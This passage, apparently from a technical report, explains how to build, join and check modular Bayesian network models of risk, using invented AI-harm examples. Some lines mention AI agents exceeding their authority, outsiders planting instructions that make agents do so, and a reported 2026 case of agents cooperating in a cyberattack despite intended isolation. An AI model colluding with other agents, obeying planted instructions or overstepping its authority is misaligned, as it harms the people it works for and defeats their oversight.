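P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + p × (1 − p) × dA × dB

Here p is the probability of the cause, and dA and dB are the amounts by which it changes the probability of each harm. For the access controls, the second term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.014, which is larger than the first term, 0.012. A cause with the same probability that changes the probability of each harm by only 0.02 contributes 0.000064, so the analyst can leave it out. Twenty such causes would contribute about 0.0013, or about a tenth of the first term, if their effects add up. For rarer harms, the first term is smaller, so even a weak shared cause may matter.

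A related problem arises in SPOOK when two objects both refer to a third, such as two units at one location. The interface between the first two no longer separates them, because they are also connected through the third. Adding the whole third object to the interface would make it huge. Pfeffer and colleagues instead moved all specifically named objects and their connections to the top level of the model. This gives correct results, but the top level grows with every named object. In an AI risk model, a particular AI model used in many pathways would also have to be at the top level.

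### What current software passes between submodels

HUGIN can flatten a model built from classes into one ordinary network. If both harm submodels use the same *Weak controls* node, the flattened network keeps the dependence between them, and the software can pass evidence in either direction. However, all the variables end up in one junction tree, as in the slowest SPOOK test.

Fenton and Neil's textbook chapter *Defining the Structure of Bayesian Networks* describes linking individual models as the most natural way to build realistic large ones. In *Improved Methods for building large-scale Bayesian Networks*, Neil and Fenton (2005) say they developed AgenaRisk, their company's commercial program, to support their work on large risk models. In the company's current software, a model can contain several networks, and each link runs from one node to one node in another network. By default,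 a link carries the marginal distribution of its source node, but it can instead carry a single summary, such as the mean, the variance or a percentile. None of the options carries a joint distribution over several nodes.

An analyst who puts the controls, harm A, harm B and the total loss in four linked networks will therefore get a probability of 0.012 that both harms occur. The simplest remedy is to put everything that shares an important cause in the same network. If the loss model must stay separate, the analyst can put A and B in one network and add a node with four states: neither harm (0.806), only A (0.074), only B (0.094) and both (0.026). The marginal distribution of this node is the joint distribution of A and B, so an ordinary link can pass it to the loss model. For ten harms, however, the node would need 1,024 states.

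The analyst can also run the linked networks once for each state of the controls. The probability that both harms occur is 0.12 in the run with weak controls and 0.0025 in the other, and weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.026. This works with any software that passes marginals, but the number of runs grows like the tables above. Five yes/no shared causes need 32 runs, and twenty need over a million.

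*Analytica A Software Tool for Uncertainty Analysis and Model Communication*, a chapter by the program's developers, describes software for policy and risk analysis that organises complex models into a hierarchy of modules. Analytica calculates uncertain results by random sampling. Modules that use the same uncertain variable use the same samples of it, which preserves the dependence between the two harms. But the program calculates forwards, from causes to effects, so observing A doesn't automatically revise the probability of weak controls.

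### Approximate answers when exact ones cost too much

Random sampling avoids large joint tables. In each run, the software draws a state for the controls and then draws A and B from the matching rows of their tables. The proportion of runs with both harms estimates the probability that both occur. With 100,000 runs, the estimate will usually be within 0.001 of 0.026. Computing time grows with the number of variables and runs, not exponentially with the width of the interfaces.

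Teams can simulate their submodels separately, but they must use the same draws for shared causes, so that if the controls are weak in one team's run 17, they are also weak in the other's. Teams that draw the controls independently will get about 0.012 again, however many runs they use.

Sampling is least accurate for extreme losses. In the example with ten harms like B, the probability that all ten occur is about 0.00002, so 100,000 runs will contain about two such cases. Importance sampling finds more of them by drawing dangerous conditions more often, then gives those runs less weight. If the software draws weak controls in 90% of runs instead of 20%, it will find about nine cases.

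Evidence causes a similar problem. To estimate the probability of B given A, the simplest method discards the 90% of runs without A. With several unlikely observations, almost no runs would be left. The software can instead set A to "yes" in every run and weight each run by the probability of A given the state of the controls drawn in that run, either 0.30 or 0.05. The weighted proportion of runs with B approaches the correct answer, 0.26. If the evidence is very unlikely, though, a few runs may carry nearly all the weight, making the estimate unreliable.

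Another approach is to pass moments, summary numbers such as means, variances and covariances (measures of how two variables vary together). *Propagating moments in probabilistic graphical models for decision support systems* (2023) presents this as a way to avoid the heavy computation of exact calculation in large networks. For A and B, the two means and the covariance, 0.014, are enough to recover the full joint distribution. Twenty yes/no variables have 20 means and 190 covariances, far fewer than the roughly one million entries in their full joint probability table.

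With more than two variables, however, these numbers no longer determine the chance of an extreme outcome. The ten harms have an expected total of 1.2 and a variance of 2.82. A bell curve with the same mean and variance gives a probability of about 0.025 for five or more harms, compared with the correct 0.073. The bell curve underestimates this probability because it is symmetrical, while the true distribution has a long tail of bad outcomes. The tail arises because developers with weak controls suffer 4 harms on average, compared with 0.5 for those with adequate controls.

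The approximation that needs the least computation replaces an uncertain probability with its average. An appendix to the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* compares this shortcut with full sampling for a model of bioterrorist attacks in which experts were unsure of each step's probability. The shortcut gives the right average probability for a sequence of steps if the uncertainties about the steps are independent. If one unknown condition makes several steps easier, the shortcut fails in the same way as the exchange of marginals. In the access-controls example, replacing the probabilities of A and B with their averages gives 0.10 × 0.12, which is again 0.012.

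## How can separate expert teams own parts of one model?

Software can join two submodels correctly only if the variables they share mean the same thing in both. A single analyst who writes both submodels will seldom define a shared variable inconsistently, but two teams can easily give the same name to different things, and the software cannot detect the mismatch.

### Two meanings of "serious incident"

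Suppose one team estimates how often companies that use AI agents have a serious incident. It counts every event that needs an emergency response and arrives at a probability of 0.20 per company per year. A second team estimates how regulators react. It has studied only incidents that cost more than 10 million dollars, and regulators suspended the company's service after half of them. Both teams call their node *Serious incident* and give it the states "yes" and "no", so the connection looks fine. (All numbers in this example, and in the later ones about AI, are invented.)

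The joined model gives a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 that regulators suspend a company's service in a given year. But only a tenth of the first team's incidents cost more than 10 million dollars, and regulators suspend the service after just 2% of the others. The correct probability is:

0.20 × (0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.0136

The joined model's estimate is too high by a factor of seven, although each team's number is right under its own definition. The error also affects decisions. If a suspension costs $100 million, a safeguard that halves the number of incidents of every size would appear to save $5 million a year in suspension costs, but would actually save $0.68 million.

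The teams could have avoided this by writing an interface agreement before they started work:

| Item | Agreement for the node *Incident* |
|---|---|
| Definition | The worst event of the period in which an AI agent's actions require an emergency response |
| States | None; minor (losses up to 10 million dollars); major (larger losses) |
| Time period | One calendar year |
| Population | One company that uses AI agents |
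| Supplier of the distribution | The incident team |

With these states, the incident team supplies 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the regulation team finds it needs a number for minor incidents, which it hasn't studied.

The time period and population need the same care. A probability of 0.20 per year is about 0.054 per quarter if the quarters are independent. For ten companies, each with that yearly probability, the probability of at least one incident in a year is 0.89 if the companies are independent, but lower if they tend to have incidents in the same years. A team that receives a number for the wrong period or population can't convert it without further assumptions. In *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020), Barons, Fonseca and colleagues recommend matching one panel's outputs exactly to what the next panel needs, with a small translation model in between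 if they don't fit.

The last row of the table deals with conflicting forecasts. Barons and colleagues give the example of flooding, which can disrupt both food production and distribution. If the production and distribution panels each forecast floods, their forecasts may conflict. The remedy is for a separate panel to forecast flood risk and for the other two to use its probability distribution as an input. *Where the Bee Sucks* (2022), on policies to protect pollinating insects, treats the oil price the same way. In a model of AI risk, one team could supply the probability of a capable AI model, and the teams for phishing, ransomware and power grids would supply only probability tables conditional on it.

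### When can teams update their parts separately?

Agreeing on the interface makes the first version of the model consistent, but each team will then collect new evidence and revise its numbers, perhaps without telling the others. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) examines when teams can safely do this. An integrating decision support system compares policies by combining the judgements of several expert panels, each with its own model. The paper was written with two applications in mind, food poverty in the English county of Warwickshire and RODOS, a European system for nuclear emergencies that followed the Chernobyl accident. In RODOS, one module passed the next a single list of averages, which discarded the uncertainty about them.

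The panels must first agree on which policies they are comparing, how to value the outcomes, and which variables depend on which. If they disagree about whether a dependence exists, Barons and colleagues include it at first, unless there is a consensus that its effect is weak, and later test whether it makes a difference.

Under the theory, the combined judgement should be the one a single person would reach after seeing all the panels' evidence. Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018) prove in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* that panels working separately can meet this standard if four conditions hold. The conditions concern the panels' parameters, which for a Bayesian network are the numbers in the probability tables.

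- **Commonly separated:** given the information that all panels share, the parameters of different panels are independent.
- **Separately informed:** once a panel's own parameters are known, the evidence it collects says nothing about anyone else's.
- **Cutting:** no panel has used evidence that another panel would also want for its own parameters but doesn't have.
- **Delegable:** the shared evidence and the evidence each panel uses for its own parameters together cover everything relevant that the system admits.

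The proof builds up in that order. The parameters start out independent, each panel's evidence leaves them independent, the other panels' evidence adds nothing about a panel's own parameters, and no further evidence remains. The result is:

P(all parameters | all evidence) = product over i of P(parameters of panel i | shared evidence, evidence of panel i)

This requires that learning about the numbers in one team's table wouldn't change what anyone believes about the numbers in another's. The events themselves can still be dependent. For example, a breach can depend heavily on whether criminals have a capable model.

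Smith and colleagues add that in object-oriented networks, one panel must be responsible for all copies of an object. If ten teams use the *Safeguard* class, only one of them may revise its detection rates.

### Evidence that concerns two teams

Leonelli and colleagues show how shared data can violate the conditions. One panel estimates how often a food becomes poisonous, and another estimates how often inspectors' checks fail. In a sample of 100 cases, each event happens 50 times, but both happen in only 5 cases. If each panel sees only its own total, each estimates 0.5, and multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.25 that the public is exposed. The estimate from the full data is about 0.05.

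Even if the panels share the full data, the answer is still 0.25 under their agreed assumption that the two events are independent once their probabilities are known. To correct it, someone also has to notice that the data contradict this assumption, which neither panel can do from its own total.

Testing a whole attack can make the teams' estimates depend on each other, even when the agreed structure is right. Suppose one team estimates the rate at which AI agents break into a network, and another the rate at which they then avoid detection. Each rate is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Testers run 100 complete attacks, and 5 succeed. That is the expected number if one rate is 0.5 and the other 0.1, and the probability of this combination rises to 99%. But either rate could be the higher one, so each team's average stays at about 0.30. Multiplying the averages gives a success rate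 of 0.089, while the correct estimate is 0.050. If the first team later learns that its rate is 0.5, the second team should lower its own to 0.1, even though it has collected no new evidence.

Better records solve this problem. If the testers also note that the agents broke in 50 times, the probability of the data splits into one factor for each team, apart from a constant:

r^50 × (1 − r)^50 × s^5 × (1 − s)^45

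Here r is the rate of breaking in and s is the rate of avoiding detection afterwards. The first team can use 50 successes in 100 attempts, and the second can use 5 in 50, without consulting each other. Smith and colleagues prove that a system that initially meets the conditions continues to meet them if all new data split in this way, and generally stops meeting them otherwise.

When the data can't be split between the teams, they suggest keeping them out of the formal calculation and using them to check its results. They compare such rules for admitting evidence to those of the Cochrane reviews in medicine, which accept only studies that meet set standards. This keeps the teams independent, but for AI risk it can leave a realistic test of a whole attack out of the calculation, even though that may be the best evidence available.

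A hidden cause can also make one team's evidence relevant to another. Suppose both teams ran their trials at companies with unusually careless staff. A high break-in rate in the first team's trials then suggests carelessness, which should make the second team doubt that its own results apply elsewhere. As with floods, the remedy is to make staff care a variable and give one team responsibility for it, but someone must first suspect that staff care matters.

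### Joining submodels that disagree about a shared quantity

Sometimes two teams have already built submodels that each contain a prior distribution for the same quantity. The simplest solution is to keep one prior and discard the other. Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2016), in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*, offer a more general method. It replaces both priors with a single pooled one and leaves everything else in the submodels as it was:

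P(x, a, b) = Ppool(x) × PA(a | x) × PB(b | x)

Here x is the shared quantity, and a and b stand for everything else in the two submodels, including their data.

Suppose two teams estimate whether an AI model has a dangerous capability. Team A starts from a probability of 0.2, and its evidence is four times as likely if the capability exists as if it doesn't. Team B starts from 0.4, and its evidence is three times as likely. The two teams' evidence together multiplies the odds by 12, but the final probability also depends on how the teams pool their priors.

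| Pooling rule | Pooled prior | After all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average the priors | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Multiply the priors and rescale | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Use only team A's prior | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Use only team B's prior | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The second rule gives the same answer as the reconciliation idiom, which forces two submodels to agree. Goudie and colleagues call the rule arguably the least intuitive, though it is the easiest to compute.

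Goudie and colleagues apply melding to an influenza outbreak in England in the winter of 2010–11. One submodel estimated the number of intensive care admissions from weekly counts of patients, and another contained indirect evidence about the same number. Earlier researchers had passed an approximate result from the first to the second. Goudie and colleagues show that this common shortcut is roughly equivalent to multiplying the two submodels' priors, so people who use it have chosen a pooling rule, perhaps without realising it.

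Melding preserves each team's beliefs given the shared quantity x, but not its beliefs about x itself. Team B's results may therefore differ from those it published before team A joined the model. The choice of rule and weights is subjective. The method also assumes that the submodels are independent once x is known, so it counts evidence twice if both teams have used it. Goudie and colleagues advise against melding when the priors conflict strongly, because the teams should first find out why.

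*Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding* (2021) extends the method to chains, in which each submodel shares quantities with its neighbours. Risk pathways often have this form, with one team's output as the next team's input. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) seeks to improve the computation.

### Stopping a distrusted submodel from changing the others

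In an ordinary Bayesian network, evidence flows in every direction, so a badly built submodel can distort a good one. Giving team A's prior full authority doesn't prevent this, because team B's evidence still counts. Cut inference blocks that evidence. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is:

Pcut(x, b | data A, data B) = P(x | data A) × P(b | x, data B)

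The trusted submodel's data alone determine x. The distrusted submodel then uses that result, with all its uncertainty, to estimate its own unknowns.

For example, careful tests might put the probability of a dangerous capability at 0.6. A second submodel uses anonymous internet reports to estimate whether misuse is widespread. In this submodel, the reports are ten times as likely if the capability exists. Its probability of widespread misuse given the reports is 0.50 with the capability and 0.05 without it.

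| | Ordinary updating | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the capability | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Probability of widespread misuse | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The cut protects the first estimate from a factor of ten that may be far too large. But if the reports are genuine, the cut discards strong evidence, and will keep doing so however many more reports arrive. It also doesn't correct the second submodel, whose errors still affect the estimate of misuse.

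*A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) explains that the result is also not an ordinary Bayesian posterior. A team that uses a cut therefore gives up Smith and colleagues' standard of matching one person who has used all the evidence. Semi-modular inference is a compromise that reduces the suspect submodel's influence without removing it. For example, if the analyst treated the reports as multiplying the odds by about 3.2 (the square root of 10), the probability of the capability would be 0.83.

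Someone has to decide which submodel to trust less. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) makes the usual assumption that only one of two submodels is wrong and that it is known which one. Teams that distrust each other's work may not agree on which one is wrong, so they should decide where to cut, and why, before they see how the cut changes the answer.

### How a team reaches its own numbers

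Experts within each team also disagree. In the Delphi method, they revise their estimates over rounds and remain anonymous, which makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines such rounds with open discussion. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. The experts then compare their answers and discuss the differences with a facilitator, without aiming for consensus. Afterwards, each expert privately estimates again, and the facilitator averages these second estimates. One of the main purposes of the discussion is to reveal when people have read the question differently, so a session with members of both teams could have exposed the two meanings of "serious incident".

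These procedures produce numbers for a graph that already exists. *BARD* extends the Delphi approach to building the network itself. Each group has one facilitator and any number of analysts, who contribute anonymously at each step, and the sixth step is a structured written report. The developers found that building a network demands much more of people than a typical Delphi task, so they let analysts work in a flexible, real-time version of Delphi and don't require the facilitator to weight everyone's numbers equally. The facilitator makes sure that the group ends up with one network. Group reasoning improved in BARD's trials, which is encouraging for a team writing a submodel, but several teams with several facilitators would still need an interface agreement.

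Experts in different countries may be unable to meet. *A Web-based Tool for Expert Elicitation in Distributed Teams* (Spaccasassi and Deleris, 2011) describes an IBM project that tried telephone interviews. The time differences were awkward, experts felt rushed while the analyst waited on the line, and many of the difficulties came from the layout of the probability tables. The website that replaced the interviews assigns nodes to experts by role and asks, in words, about one combination of parent states at a time. Experts see the full table only after filling it in. They can also add comments, for example to record an assumption that the question left open.

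In a related experiment, about 70 Stanford graduate students used the tool to fill in a six-node network about finding a job. Some groups answered questions about parent nodes before child nodes, and another did the reverse. The order affected how comfortable the students felt and how long they took. All the students finished, but the network was small and they received course credit.

### Can language models write the first draft?

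A language model can propose a graph in minutes, which might spare experts the tedious early stages. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares such drafts with published networks and measures error as the number of arcs that someone would have to add, remove or reverse.

PromptBN, which relies on a language model alone, made no errors on two small textbook networks, Asia (eight variables) and Cancer (five). ReActBN also made no errors on Cancer, and had the best results of the methods compared on six of nine networks. Conventional algorithms that learn from data alone did well on small networks but much worse on larger ones, such as Hailfinder.

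Perfect scores on Asia and Cancer are weak evidence of how well the language model would do on new subjects, because both networks have appeared in textbooks and software manuals for decades and the model may have memorized them. The best result on a large network can also still contain many errors. Newer language models may well do better than those of 2025, but most AI risk pathways have no accepted graph against which to count the models' errors.

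Counting arcs also treats all errors as equal. A missing arc from a shared cause can make extreme losses look far too unlikely, but it counts the same as an unnecessary arc between two minor variables.

Language models can also supply probabilities. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) gives them the graph of a real network and asks for the distribution of each node given its parents. Using these answers as a starting point improved the results even when many data samples were available. This suggests that a team could take its first guess from a language model and correct it with its own data.

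Teams that work separately can still make the same error. If five teams take their first guesses from the same language model, and it overestimates how well criminals can use AI, all five submodels will err in the same direction. The teams' parameters are then no longer independent, and the combined model will look more certain than it should. The same applies to simulated experts, which SaferAI tried in its cyberattack study. The teams could record which numbers came from a language model and treat its possible bias as a shared cause of error.

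### When a team leaves

Smith and colleagues require only that an audit trail exists and that the panel can defend its judgements if asked. They don't expect it to explain routinely how it reached its numbers. The panel can't answer questions once it has disbanded, so it has to put its explanation in writing before then.

Suppose a new team inherits the *Safeguard* class, which estimates that fully staffed teams detect 50% of attacks by criminals with a capable model. A new field study reports 40 detections in 100 attacks. If the old figure came from 2 detections in 4 trials, pooling the data gives 42 in 104, or 40%. If it came from 200 in 400, the result is 240 in 500, or 48%. The new team therefore needs the old counts as well as the percentage. It also needs to know whether the old estimate already drew on part of the new study, since it would otherwise count that part twice.

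For each submodel, the departing team should therefore leave:

- the interface agreement, with earlier versions and the names of the teams that rely on each output
- the source and date of every number, and how much evidence supports it
- the individual experts' estimates, since an average of 0.5 may come from two people who both said 0.5 or from one who said 0.1 and one who said 0.9
- the evidence already used, and the evidence the team rejected, with its reasons
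- the arcs that the team considered and left out, and why
- any pooling rules, cuts or drafts by language models

The entry on omitted arcs is the easiest to neglect, because a finished graph doesn't show them. A successor who sees no arc from *Fully staffed* to *Blocked* can't tell whether the old team had evidence that staffing matters only through detection or had never considered the arc.

Each submodel also needs a named owner from the day the old team leaves. A new owner can revise the numbers inside *Safeguard* on their own if the evidence meets the conditions for separate updating, but every team that uses *Blocked* must agree to any change in its meaning.

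## How is a modular model checked, and what must be rechecked after a change?

A team that takes over a submodel needs to know whether its numbers are reliable, and which other results to check after changing one. The best time to check a model is during construction, because an error in the graph takes much less work to correct before experts have filled in the tables that depend on the graph.

### Building in stages

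Neil and colleagues divide the construction of a large network into six stages:

1. Define the problem.
2. Match each part of the expert's description to an idiom.
3. Combine the resulting graphs into objects.
4. Fill in the probability tables of each object.
5. Join the objects into one network.
6. Run the network to validate it.

After each stage, the modeller checks the result against the requirements of the previous stage and the original problem. If the result fails, the work can return to any earlier stage. For example, an expert filling in the probability table for an AI capability test result may be unable to give a probability without knowing whether the questions had leaked into the training data. The graph then lacks a node for leakage, and the modeller has to add it before asking for more probabilities.

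Neil and colleagues prefer to validate a model against real data or expert opinions that were not used to build it. They also compare different experts' answers and ask for the same probabilities again later. If an expert says 0.3 in March and 0.6 in May without having learned anything in between, the estimate may be unreliable.

*Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (Mahoney and Laskey, 1996) describes building a set of military networks, most with a hundred or more nodes, for a system that would have thousands. Mahoney and Laskey expected to go through the whole process several times, because they thought experts and modellers understand the problem better once they have watched a prototype run. They borrowed the spiral model from software engineering, which repeats a cycle of design, development, operation and evaluation. Their first prototype covered a few types of unit at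 a single moment and left out sensor reports, which they added later for some sensors. Laskey's university course slides, *Knowledge Engineering* (2019), still present the same cycle.

A prototype often needs information from a submodel that doesn't exist yet. Mahoney and Laskey fill the gap with a stub, one or more simple variables with rough numbers. In their system, a single yes/no node for whether the terrain suited an activity stood in for a terrain database. In the access-controls example, the team for harm A (misuse by outsiders) could use a stub that gives weak controls a probability of 0.2 before anyone has modelled why controls are weak. The team would have to repeat its tests when the real submodel replaced the stub.

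### Testing a submodel by itself

Setting the inputs to their extremes is a quick way to find gross errors. The *Safeguard* class has two yes/no inputs, so the modeller can run all four combinations. The probability that the team blocks an attack is higher when the team is fully staffed and lower when criminals have a capable model, as it should be. Swapping two rows of the table for *Detected* would reverse at least one of these comparisons in five of the six possible cases. The exception is swapping 0.50 and 0.60, which reverses none of them.

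Known cases can reveal errors of that sort. Suppose the company has records, not used to build the class, of 50 attacks on fully staffed teams by criminals without a capable model. The class gives a probability of 0.73 that such an attack fails, so about 36 of the 50 should have failed. A count of 35 would be reassuring, but 25 would suggest an error, because chance would produce 25 or fewer failures less than one time in a thousand if 0.73 were right.

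Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers deserve more of the experts' time. For a fully staffed team facing a capable model, the formula is:

P(blocked) = 0.8 × d + 0.1 × (1 − d) = 0.1 + 0.7 × d

where d is the probability of detection. If the experts' estimates of d range from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability that the attack fails ranges from 0.31 to 0.59. If they place the figure of 0.8 between 0.75 and 0.85, the result only moves between 0.425 and 0.475 (with d at 0.5). The next field study should therefore measure detection.

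Mahoney and Laskey instead measured sensitivity to evidence, which they call importance analysis. They chose one variable, such as how long a missile unit would stay in place, and calculated how much learning the value of each other variable would change its probabilities. For a Scud missile battery, the battery's current activity scored 36 and the activity of the unit it supported scored 20, while the threat from artillery scored almost nothing. Experts reviewed these rankings, and the modellers corrected the inconsistencies the experts found. This is a sensible way to involve people who don't think in conditional probabilities, since they can still notice when a variable ranks much too high.

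Checking one variable at a time can miss the effects of combinations. If criminals need both a stolen password and an exploit, each may have a low score on its own, even though together they make a breach nearly certain. Mahoney and Laskey suggest sampling combinations of evidence to find such effects.

Mahoney and Laskey used two other kinds of test. In an elicitation review, experts reread all the definitions, states, independence assumptions and probabilities of a submodel together. With several experts involved, this review was critical for consistency, and it convinced Mahoney and Laskey that a project needs one central store of definitions. They also wrote scenarios with the experts, each with a few pieces of evidence and one or two results, and the experts judged whether the results were reasonable. The scenarios should include rare and unexpected conditions, although experts find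 these hardest to judge.

Mahoney and Laskey insist that evaluation should look for problems on which the model fails, rather than try to make it look good. Their system was still too early in its development for them to have tested whether it met its users' needs. Their account therefore shows that a real project could carry out these tests, but not how many errors the tests catch.

### Testing the connections

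The software from the SERENE project, which Neil and colleagues used for their safety networks, joins two nodes only if they have the same type and the same labels or intervals. This prevents a modeller from connecting a node with three states to one with two. But if two teams number their states from 0 to 3, and one uses 3 for the strongest access controls while the other uses it for the weakest, the software would still accept the connection and reverse the meaning of every result that depended on it.

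In a simple test, each team describes a real or imagined developer for every state of a shared node, and the other team says which state it would choose for that developer. This would also have exposed the two meanings of "serious incident", which had identical labels.

### Testing the whole model

Once the submodels are connected, the analyst can enter evidence in one and read its effect in another. Both teams should write down the result they expect before anyone runs the model, because it is easy to find an explanation for almost any number afterwards. The access-controls model, in which harm B is an AI agent exceeding its authority, should give these results:

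| Evidence entered | Result read | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | Weak controls | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Harm A | Harm B | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Harm A, with weak controls already entered | Harm B | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the probability of harm B will stay at 0.12 if the software passes only marginals or if one of the submodels isn't connected to the controls. In the third row, the probability should not change. If it does, some path between the harms bypasses the controls, and the teams need to check whether it is intentional. They also need to list any deliberate cuts, which stop evidence in a distrusted submodel from affecting a trusted one, because a test across a cut should show no effect in the trusted part.

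A large model has too many combinations of evidence to test them all. With 20 yes/no evidence nodes, each of which may be "yes", "no" or unobserved, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Mahoney and Laskey expect well-designed submodels to reduce this problem, because conditional independence makes many combinations redundant. For instance, someone testing harm B with the controls fixed doesn't need to vary the evidence about harm A. But they add that the independence between submodels has to be verified. Running the model can't verify it, because the software calculates its results on the assumption that the graph is correct.

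### Errors that lie between submodels

Suppose neither harm team had thought of access controls. Team A's figure of 0.10 and team B's figure of 0.12 would each match that team's incident records, and both submodels would pass every single-submodel test described above. The missing shared cause would show only in records that cover both harms at the same developers. Over 1,000 developer-years (one developer observed for one year each), the harms would occur together in about 12 if they were independent, compared with 26 if both depend on access controls. Over 100 developer-years, the expected numbers are 1.2 and 2.6, which are too close to distinguish. Most AI harms will have fewer records than this, so the teams will usually have to work out together what single failing could cause both harms.

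Double-counted evidence is just as hard to find by checking a submodel on its own. Team A might have a node for an audit report, and team B might have one for a regulator's letter that only repeats the audit. With the numbers from the earlier audit example, the probability of weak controls in the joined model would be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the probability of harm B would be 0.33 instead of 0.225. The fix is to give the audit finding its own node, with one owner, and make the letter a child of that node.

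The same evidence can also enter the model once through a table and again as an observation. For example, team A may have raised its estimate for developers with weak controls because of an incident at one developer. If an analyst later uses the model to assess that developer and enters the incident as evidence, the incident is counted twice. A register that lists evidence by its original source, with every table and node that depends on it, would expose both errors.

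The third error is a missing arc between submodels that no team was responsible for. For example, outsiders who misuse a system (harm A) might plant instructions that cause its agents to exceed their authority (harm B), so A would directly affect B. Team A may stop once it has estimated A, while team B considers only the inputs it agreed to receive. With nine pathway submodels of ten variables each, asking about all 3,600 pairs of variables in different submodels would take too long. Someone can instead ask, for each variable and each other submodel, whether the variable directly influences anything in that submodel. This takes 90 × 8 = 720 questions, or 27 × 8 = 216 if only three outputs per submodel may influence other submodels.

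Langseth and Nielsen tried questions of this kind on their colleagues, using the car insurance network. They told the colleagues which nodes belonged to which class but removed all the arcs. One question was whether a person's age could directly influence anything in the *Driver* submodel. Of the 702 possible arcs between the 27 nodes, the answers ruled out all but 253, which included all 52 arcs in the network. This took about ten minutes. The result is encouraging, but most adults know something about cars and drivers. People who understand AI agents may know very little about power grids, so they could rule out an arc that exists.

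### Three changes that leave one number the same

A model that passed all its tests may fail them after a small revision. The table below compares the original access-controls model with three revised versions, each made directly from the original.

| | Original | New number for A | Replacement for A | New arc from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
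| Probability of both | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Probability of B after observing A | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The probability of B is 0.12 in every column. If team B watched only this number, it would miss all three changes.

The smallest change is a new number inside a submodel. Suppose new evidence raises the probability of harm A with weak controls from 0.30 to 0.50. Team B's table and the overall probability of harm B are still correct. But harm A is now stronger evidence of weak controls, so the probability of B after observing A rises to 0.30. Observing that A did not occur now lowers the probability of B to 0.091 instead of 0.104. The probability that both harms occur rises by more than half, so anyone who used the old figure to set a financial reserve needs to know that another team's table has changed.

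The analyst can use d-separation to find the results that need rechecking. The analyst imagines an extra parent of A that represents the choice of numbers in A's table. A new number can affect a result only if the evidence leaves that result connected to the imaginary node. Without evidence, A blocks the path from this node to B because it is an unobserved common effect of the imaginary node and the controls. Observing A opens the path. If the analyst also enters the state of the controls, the path is blocked again, and the probability of B is 0.40 or 0.05, as before.

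The next change is to replace a whole submodel with another that has the same interface. Suppose a new team for harm A has good incident records, but they don't show which developers had weak controls, so the team enters a probability of 0.10 for both states of the controls. The new submodel still has the state of the controls as an input and produces the right overall probability. It also passes the subtype rule, which only checks that the connections fit. But the input no longer has any effect, so the two harms become independent in the joined model and the probability of both occurring falls to 0.012.

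The modeller can find this error by comparing the old and new submodels for every combination of inputs. Here there are only two combinations, for which the old version gives 0.30 and 0.05 and the new one gives 0.10 both times. If the two versions agreed for every combination, replacing the old one would not change any result outside the submodel, unless a user entered evidence at an encapsulated node. If they disagree, the new team should explain each difference. A submodel with ten yes/no inputs would have 1,024 combinations, which is another reason to keep interfaces small.

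The largest of the three changes is a new dependence. If the teams accept that misuse by outsiders can lead agents to exceed their authority, harm B needs an arc from harm A. Its table grows from two rows to four, and only team B's experts can supply the new numbers:

| Controls | Harm A | Probability of harm B |
|---|---|---|
| weak | yes | 0.75 |
| weak | no | 0.25 |
| adequate | yes | 0.24 |
| adequate | no | 0.04 |

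The experts have to reconsider the whole table, including the rows without harm A, and they need to know how the earlier team obtained its numbers. If the old figures of 0.40 and 0.05 came from developers in general, some of whom had suffered harm A, they are averages. With weak controls, 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40. Keeping 0.40 for developers without harm A would then count the effect of misuse twice and raise the overall probability of B from 0.12 to 0.149.

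The new arc also changes what must be rechecked in future. Raising the probability of A with weak controls to 0.50 used to leave the probability of B at 0.12, but now raises it to 0.14. And if another team has meanwhile added an arc from B to A, the joined graph has a cycle, even though neither team's own graph has one.

New evidence may also require arcs between instances of one class. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents cooperated in a cyberattack although the company had intended them to operate in isolation, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that delegated work to one another. A model with one instance per agent and no arcs between them can't represent such cooperation or delegation, and changing the probabilities in its tables wouldn't fix that. Its modellers would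 have to add a shared cause, such as whether the agents can communicate, or let one agent's actions influence another's.

### Pooling data across instances

All instances of a class share the same tables, so data about any of them can improve the estimate for all. Langseth and Nielsen add up the cases from every instance and treat the total as data about the class. Leaving aside any prior estimate, the formula for one row of a table is:

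estimated probability = cases with the outcome, summed over instances / all cases in that row, summed over instances

Suppose ten fully staffed monitoring teams each face 20 attacks by criminals with a capable model, and the teams detect half of the attacks. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.11 for an estimate from one team and about 0.035 for the pooled estimate from all 200 attacks.

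Langseth and Nielsen tested pooling on their model of a farm with two milk cows and two meat cows. They generated artificial data from a known network, deleted a quarter of the values at random, and used an algorithm to recover the graph and the tables. The algorithm needed less data when it treated cows of the same type as instances of one class. But the cows of each type were identical in the network that produced the data, so the test shows how much pooling helps when its main assumption is true and does not cover real teams that differ.

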